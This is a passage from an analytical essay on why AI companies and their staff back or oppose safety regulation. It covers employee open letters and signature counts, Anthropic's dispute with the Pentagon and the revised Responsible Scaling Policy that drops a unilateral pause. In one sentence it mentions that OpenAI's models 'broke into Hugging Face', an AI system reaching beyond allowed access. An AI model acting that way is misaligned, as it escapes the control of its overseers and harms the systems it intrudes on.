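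The signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, and xAI's head of legal. Signatories also had a personal interest, since the bill would have protected employees who reported risks. The 120 people who signed, some of them former employees, were a tiny number compared with these companies' total staff.

Former employees may also have left because they disagreed. After OpenAI opposed an AI safety bill, some of its former staff wrote that they had joined to make its systems safe and "resigned from OpenAI because we lost trust" that it would develop them responsibly (DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*). The Markup (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent supporter of the bill, believes advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. If people with such views leave and people without them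 stay, a company's workforce gradually comes to agree with its leaders, so the company's policy influences its workforce's beliefs as well as being influenced by them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They reasoned that companies and countries face too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Willison counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

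In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a count of signatures on the first evening. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

The order matches how often each company supported the four state bills. Anthropic supported three, OpenAI one and Google none. With three companies, though, a match would happen by chance one time in six. Google's figure is also unreliable because the signature count includes people from other parts of Google, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. Measured against all of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees, the share would be about 0.1%.

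Unlike the SB 1047 letter, this statement didn't set employees against their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It also asked for little. The signatories wanted the option of a pause, but not a pause itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

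People with very different views could therefore sign, and The Decoder notes that the signatories disagree with one another. One signatory from OpenAI wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping", while another thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Far fewer employees had signed an earlier, stricter statement. The October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence had signatures from only six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind, according to the Future of Life Institute. Rising concern probably explains some of the difference, because the two statements appeared nine months apart and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in between. But the difference also suggests that most signatures on the 2026 statement reflected support for preparing to slow down rather than for actually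 slowing down.

### Who chooses to sign

People sign a statement only if they agree with it and are willing to say so. Suppose half the staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the statement. If one in five of those who agreed signed at Anthropic and one in fifteen signed at OpenAI, 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's would sign. The observed gap between the two companies could therefore appear even if their employees held the same beliefs.

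Speaking out is probably riskier for employees at some companies than at others. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Anthropic promises in its safety policy that non-disparagement agreements won't stop staff from raising safety concerns, while the Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for actively enforcing such an agreement. Anthropic employees may even feel pressure to sign, because the chief executive and several co-founders have signed, which gives ambitious employees a reason to do the same.

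Nearly a quarter of the early signatories (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The list also includes many people who work on safety, along with software engineers, salespeople and a recruiter. Safety researchers know more about the dangers than most of their colleagues, but they also chose their jobs because they were worried, and their teams would gain if companies spent more on safety.

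Employees also have a financial stake. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, writes that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic will soon be worth tens of millions of dollars, and that some will soon be billionaires. A slowdown could cost them a lot of money, which makes their signatures more credible, but it could also protect the value of their shares if it stopped competitors from catching up.

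Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, offers a rare comparison of the two companies' cultures. He signed "Pacing the Frontier" and resigned in September 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race", and that neither company was acting responsibly. This is the account of one unhappy former employee, but it supports the idea that two companies with similar products hold different beliefs. It also suggests that stronger beliefs may not make a company more cautious.

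### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. It forfeited its contract, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. In the same week, Anthropic loosened a different set of limits.

The refusal is a costly signal because Anthropic risked losing the work to its closest rivals. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. All three companies sold closed models and could have used the revenue. Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier.

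Some employees of those rivals took Anthropic's side. More than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed a letter by the evening of 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported hundreds of signatures. The signatories urged their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the same demands. The letter said the government was trying to make each company fear the others would give in, which would work only while none knew where the others stood.

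Anthropic, like its competitors, had relaxed an earlier ban on military work, so the dispute doesn't show that it avoids such work. In June, an interviewer pressed Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the American campaign against Iran. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

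A better reputation probably made up for some of Anthropic's losses. Axios called it "the darling of America's AI boom" that winter and spring, and by May it was the world's most valuable startup. But its leaders couldn't have known this would happen in February, when they faced an angry customer with the power to damage the company in other ways. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for some of its principles, but weaker evidence about its stance on safety bills, because a company could object to surveillance and autonomous weapons without expecting an AI catastrophe.

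### The pause that Anthropic gave up

On 24 February, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

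An appendix says when Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could replace or greatly accelerate top research teams:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

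Anthropic has promised to delay when it has enough of a lead to do so, or when its rivals are being equally careful, but neither condition applies in a close race with a careless competitor.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. The company also blamed politics, complaining that governments had turned towards competitiveness and that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level", according to Firstpost.

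A sincere company could reason this way. Suppose, for example, that it values avoiding a catastrophe at $500 billion. Pausing alone would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $0.5 billion to the company, but would cost it $5 billion in lost sales. A pause by everyone would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, worth $10 billion, and would cost it only $3 billion because its rivals would stop too. The company should therefore refuse to pause alone but campaign for a rule that makes everyone pause. A company that cared nothing about catastrophe would also refuse to pause alone, and would oppose the rule unless it shifted more than $3 billion from rivals to the company.

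The old promise to pause was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they point out that the new policy didn't lower any existing protection.

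But Anthropic had benefited from letting people believe in the stronger promise. Karnofsky, who led the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where a commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as "very much such an explicit commitment". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its word. If the pledge helped Anthropic recruit staff and win trust, the company benefited from promising a sacrifice and withdrew the promise before having to make it.

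The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The companies' leaders hold different views about catastrophe, and Meta's business is unlike Anthropic's, so competition is the most likely shared cause and seems to have outweighed the differences in belief.

Williams and Freund argued that if no company can stay careful on its own, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone, and that it had so far done less than its own reasoning implied. Anthropic did push harder afterwards. In June it proposed a regulator that could block releases, and in July it backed compulsory outside evaluations in Massachusetts. This sequence fits the belief hypothesis well, but it also fits a company that has dropped a burden it carried alone and now wants rules that burden its rivals too.

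### When beliefs shape the business

Beliefs about risk can shape a company's business model, so the two are not always competing explanations. A founder who fears that people will misuse powerful models has a good reason to keep the weights private. The company then earns its money from controlled access, and rules that require control cost it less than they cost an open-weight rival. When the company endorses a safety bill, the founder's fear and the company's financial interest are both reasons to do so.

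Suppose that 90% of fearful founders and 50% of unworried ones keep their models closed. Suppose also that 60% of closed developers and 20% of open ones support a safety bill, whatever their founders think. Support among the fearful founders' companies would then be

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

and among the unworried founders' companies

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

Belief would predict support even though every company was following its financial interest. Someone who saw only the 16-point gap might conclude that fearful companies were acting on principle.

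Comparing closed developers with one another partly solves this problem, because it holds the release policy fixed. This comparison would remove the gap in the example, but a gap remains among real closed developers, where Anthropic has supported more safety bills than OpenAI or Google. Developers' beliefs could therefore directly affect their positions on regulation, though these companies also differ in their customers and other businesses.

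Interests can also shape beliefs, and leaders often fear the danger that their own product seems to prevent. Amodei, whose company sells controlled access to its models, worries about misuse. Zuckerberg said in 2024, when Meta was giving its models away, that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI. Mistral told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe is a risk, and that open models are the check on it. All of them may be sincere, because people find it easier to believe in dangers that their work reduces than in dangers that it creates.

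Meta shows how hard it is to tell whether a company's beliefs about risk or its business model came first. Before joining Meta in 2025 to lead its AI work, Alexandr Wang co-wrote a paper warning that rogue actors could use superintelligent AI to engineer biological weapons. After he joined, Meta expanded its safety framework and launched its first closed frontier model. Wang's beliefs may have influenced the decision to keep the model closed, or Meta may have wanted a closed model for commercial reasons and hired someone whose views suited it. Meta's known positions on American safety bills didn't change.

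A reputation for safety can also tie belief to profit. Axios argues that the caution and stubbornness that isolated Anthropic politically also helped establish its lead. Businesses may prefer a careful supplier, and researchers who fear AI may refuse to work anywhere else. About one in ten Anthropic employees, including several co-founders and many senior researchers, publicly supported "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. A company that depends on such people would have a commercial reason to support safety bills even if its chief executive no longer believed in the danger.
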